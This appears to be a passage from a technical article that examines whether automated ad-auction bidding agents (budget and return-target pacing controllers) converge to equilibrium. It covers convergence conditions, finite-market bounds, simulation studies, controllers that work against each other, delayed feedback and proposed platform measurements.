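An advertiser's win share on a type is its weight divided by the sum of all weights, where the weight is its typical bid raised to the power $1/\sigma$. At $\sigma=1/2$ the weight is the square of the typical bid, so an advertiser that typically bids 2 dollars against a single rival's 1 dollar wins 4/(4+1), or 80%, of the impressions.

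In this model the ratio of a rival's price effect (higher payments on slots the advertiser keeps) to its displacement effect (lost slots) is the same for every rival on a type, and it depends only on $\sigma$ and the advertiser's win share $w$:

$$\rho=\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}\cdot\frac{(1-w)^{-(1-\sigma)}-1}{w}.$$

| Win share ($\sigma=1/2$) | Ratio $\rho$ | Part of the price effect that displacement does not offset |
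|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.83 | None |
| 61.8% | 1.00 | None |
| 80% | 1.55 | 35% |
| 86.6% | 2.00 | 50% |
| 95% | 3.66 | 73% |

Own-spend dominance holds when less than half of the price effect remains, which is the case for an advertiser that wins less than 86.6% of impressions on every type it spends money on. The condition can also hold for an advertiser that dominates some types if it faces competition on others. If 30% of its spending goes to types where it wins 95% of impressions and the rest to types where it wins 60%, the remaining price effect is 0.30 × 73%, or 22%. If 70% goes to the types where it wins 95%, the remaining effect is 51%, and the advertiser narrowly fails this test. It might still meet the condition itself, because the test ignores that effects on different types can cancel out.

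Win shares change as multipliers change, so convergence requires the limit to hold at every combination the agents might pass through. An advertiser's win share is highest when it bids its full value and every rival has its lowest possible multiplier, which is the rival's budget divided by the total value of all the slots to it. Suppose that even then, on every type, each advertiser has at least $N$ rivals whose typical bids are at least a fraction $c$ of its own. Pacing converges to a unique equilibrium if

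$$N>c^{-1/\sigma}\left(\frac{1}{w^*}-1\right),$$

where $w^*$ is the win share at which the ratio is 2. The table gives the number of rivals this requires.

| Rivals' lowest typical bid, relative to the advertiser's full bid | $\sigma=1/2$ | $\sigma=1/4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1/5 | 4 | 57 |
| 1/10 | 16 | 898 |

The condition is easy to meet when budgets are generous but gets harder as they shrink. If all advertisers have similar values but their budgets cover only a tenth of what the slots are worth to them, each needs 16 rivals on every type at $\sigma=1/2$, or 1,548 if budgets cover only a hundredth. The number also rises when values are more predictable, because a weaker rival is then less likely to bid unusually high.

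With sixteen rivals, convergence is guaranteed but can be slow. If every agent repeatedly switches to its best response, each round is guaranteed to close only about 4% of the remaining distance to equilibrium, compared with half when there are 100 such rivals. These figures are pessimistic because they allow for the case in which all of an advertiser's rivals have their lowest multipliers at once.

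No matter how many bidders compete elsewhere in the market, this condition can fail in the segment that Afiouni and Kroer consider risky, where one advertiser wins by a wide margin over much weaker rivals. A likely example is a company bidding on searches for its own brand name.

### Finite markets

The logit model assumes a continuous supply of slots. Afiouni and Kroer show that in a finite market, agents that jump to their best responses reach an approximate equilibrium if the slots are a large enough random sample from a continuous market in which own-spend dominance holds with some margin.

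The guarantee needs a very large sample. Suppose 10 advertisers each have a budget per auction equal to a tenth of the highest possible value, and an error of 10% is acceptable, meaning that no advertiser exceeds its budget and any that leaves more than 10% of it unspent has a multiplier of at least 0.9. For 95% confidence, the theorem requires at least 525 million slots. With 1,000 advertisers, it requires at least 64 billion. Conitzer, Stier-Moses and colleagues write that a real market may hold tens of billions of auctions in a day, so samples of this size are conceivable. But if budgets were a thousandth of the highest value, the theorem would require at least 10,000 times as many slots.

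The proof probably requires more than is necessary. The result also implies that, unless PPAD-hard problems have fast solutions, any hardness proof for errors this small must use some markets that do not closely resemble a well-behaved continuous one. But the finite-market theorem does not cover the small-step controllers that most platforms use.

### What simulations with realistic data found

Conitzer, Stier-Moses and colleagues tested second-price budget pacing on 2,450 randomly generated markets and 450 built from real bidding data. For the markets built from real data, they took 50 samples, each covering one hour of auctions in one country. They kept the 10 advertisers who took part in the most auctions and grouped the slots into 8 to 15 clusters. They then searched for the best and worst equilibria, limiting each search to five minutes.

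Second-price markets can have several equilibria, but revenue rarely depended on which one was reached. It was the same in the best and worst equilibria in at least about 97% of the random markets where both could be computed, although the largest gap was 44%. Solutions were found for 43 of the 50 country-hours, and revenue differed in only one, by 0.03%. Li and Tang's simulations with return targets often found large gaps between equilibria, so the result may not hold for constraints other than budgets. The ten most active advertisers are also likely to face close competition, and the data omit smaller advertisers in narrow segments, where wide margins are more likely.

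Conitzer, Stier-Moses and colleagues also ran the budget rule in repeated auctions. When all agents started from the same arbitrary multiplier, the results depended heavily on the step size, and agents that started low often had not reached equilibrium by the end. Starting them from the equilibrium of a compressed version of the market worked better. On the realistic data, this start led to less regret with its worst step size than any uniform start did with its best. A platform could therefore improve its controllers by calculating starting points from recent auctions.

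In another test, 20 random markets started at equilibrium, and no advertiser's share of any slot type ever differed from its equilibrium share by more than 7 percentage points. This is weak evidence of stability because the step size was only 0.0001. If the markets had at most 14 types of slot, as in the rest of the study, a run had at most 700 auctions. A multiplier that started at 0.5 would then have stayed between about 0.48 and 0.52.

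Deng, Mao and colleagues (2023) studied return targets in *Non-uniform Bid-scaling and Equilibria for Different Auctions*. They ran 100 simulations, each with 100 advertisers and a million searches. Up to 15 advertisers competed for four slots on each search, and every agent updated its multiplier 25 times. They measured convergence by adding up the gaps between what advertisers' slots were worth (after scaling by their targets) and what they paid, then dividing by revenue.

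This measure dropped close to zero within 5 to 10 rounds, whereas it never falls below about a quarter in the ring of three advertisers from the section on cycles. The simulated markets therefore came close to settling. Because the measure is weighted by money, it could still miss small advertisers whose bids kept moving.

The simulated markets also had cheap wins. In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction, which extends second-price rules to several slots, the average multiplier was 3.66. An agent can afford to bid that far above value only if it wins other slots well below value. Cheap wins are therefore not enough to cause a cycle without a loop like the one in the ring.

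Convergence was less complete when agents could use different multipliers for different groups of searches. In generalized second-price auctions, the platform's profit then rose by 0.5% and total value fell by 0.35%. Deng, Mao and colleagues interpret such divergence between profit and value as a sign that some advertisers were not meeting their targets exactly. They drew their data from random distributions designed to resemble ad auctions, not from a platform's records, so the results depend on how close the resemblance is.

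### Controllers that work against each other

A single advertiser's software can be unstable even if its rivals do nothing unusual. *A Field Guide for Pacing Budget and ROS Constraints* (Balseiro, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of combining a budget controller with a return-target controller. The study used a large platform's auction data to model 10,000 randomly selected campaigns, then simulated each campaign 10 times over a day split into ten-minute periods.

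In the joint method, one formula combines the shadow prices of the budget and return constraints. In the minimum method, each controller computes a bid and the agent uses the lower one. In the sequential method, the return controller passes its bid to the budget controller, which scales it again. The benchmark is the value that the best fixed multiplier would deliver on average within both constraints.

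| Method | Campaigns that met the return target | Campaigns that missed it by at most 20% or met it | Value from the latter, relative to the benchmark for all campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 62% | 80% | 83% |
| Minimum | 49% | 80% | 88% |
| Sequential | 11% | 26% | 33% |

In the campaign that Balseiro and colleagues show as typical, the multiplier settled under the joint and minimum methods. Under the sequential method it kept swinging, because the two controllers offset each other's changes. Suppose the return controller's factor is 2 and the advertiser is paying too much, so the controller cuts the factor to 1.5. Spending falls below the allowance, so the budget controller raises its factor from 1 to 1.33. The bid returns to twice the value, and the advertiser is still paying too much.

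The sequential arrangement matters because it can arise without anyone choosing it. Balseiro and colleagues explain that platforms built budget pacing first, and other teams or outside companies added return-target bidding on top. An agency's agent that sends bids to a platform with its own budget pacing could create the same arrangement.

The study simulated each campaign separately against prices from a stable random source, so it does not show how controllers interact across advertisers. Balseiro and colleagues expect their guarantees for the minimum method to extend to markets where everyone uses it, but only under strong assumptions like those Balseiro and Gur needed for budgets.

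### What the models leave out

Advertisers can change the budgets and targets that the convergence theorems hold fixed. Meta warns that its system needs time to learn the new optimal bid after a budget change, and that bids are not optimal in the meantime. It advises advertisers to make at most two or three changes a day, early in the day. X advises starting with a target cost above the one the advertiser wants and lowering it gradually, so the equilibrium moves from the start when a campaign follows this advice.

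Sales data may also arrive days after the click. Let $x_t$ be the gap between an agent's multiplier and the right one on day $t$. Suppose the agent corrects a fraction $a$ of the gap each day, but its data are $d$ days old:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-a\,x_{t-d}.$$

A standard result for this equation is that the gap shrinks to zero only if

$$a<2\sin\frac{\pi}{2(2d+1)}.$$

An agent settles only if its daily correction, as a multiple of its error, stays below a limit. That limit is 2 with fresh data, 1 with day-old data and about 0.21 with week-old data. An agent that corrects a quarter of its error each day settles smoothly with fresh data but never settles with week-old data, even if no rival reacts to it. X's agents start pacing towards a target cost per action only after about 10 conversions, so small campaigns may spend a long time without useful feedback.

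An agent can avoid the delay by using predicted sales, but then it relies on accurate predictions. If they are 20% too high, an agent that seems to pay 10 dollars per sale really pays 12. A constant error has the same effect as changing the agent's target, so the market could still settle, but at the wrong bids. If the predictions change when the platform retrains its models, the equilibrium would move again.

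Most of the models also assume that all agents follow the same type of rule. On X, the bidders include agencies, outside buying platforms and advertisers who set their own maximum bids. Google's tool for buying across exchanges may raise bids when market prices are high if the advertiser has told it to prioritize spending the full budget, according to the company's *Automated bid strategies*. Nobody has proved that a market with such a mix of bidders settles.

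### Measurements that would answer the question

Testing how common the hard cases are requires the two highest bids in each auction, which only the platforms have. If one rival sets all of an advertiser's prices, the advertiser meets own-spend dominance when the slots it won by less than 1% account for more than 0.5% of its spending. If several rivals set its prices, it is enough for the same to hold for each rival separately. A platform could publish the share of total spending from advertisers that fail this test without revealing anyone's bids.

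A more direct measurement is the variance of live multipliers. A platform could select campaigns whose budgets and targets had not changed for several weeks, remove the regular daily and weekly patterns, and report how much the multipliers still moved. Yang and colleagues suggest such movement as an indicator of regret, so a low variance would mean that these advertisers lose little from unsettled bidding.

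A high variance could have several causes, and an experiment could tell them apart. The platform would cut every controller's step size to a tenth in an isolated part of the market:

- If the movement comes from the randomness of individual auctions, it should narrow to roughly a third.
- If controllers were overreacting to their own errors, the swings should disappear.
- If the agents are in a cycle like that of the three-advertiser ring, the multipliers should cover the same range as before but take about ten times as long.

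The platform would have to run the experiment for longer than one of the slower cycles, during a period of fairly stable demand.
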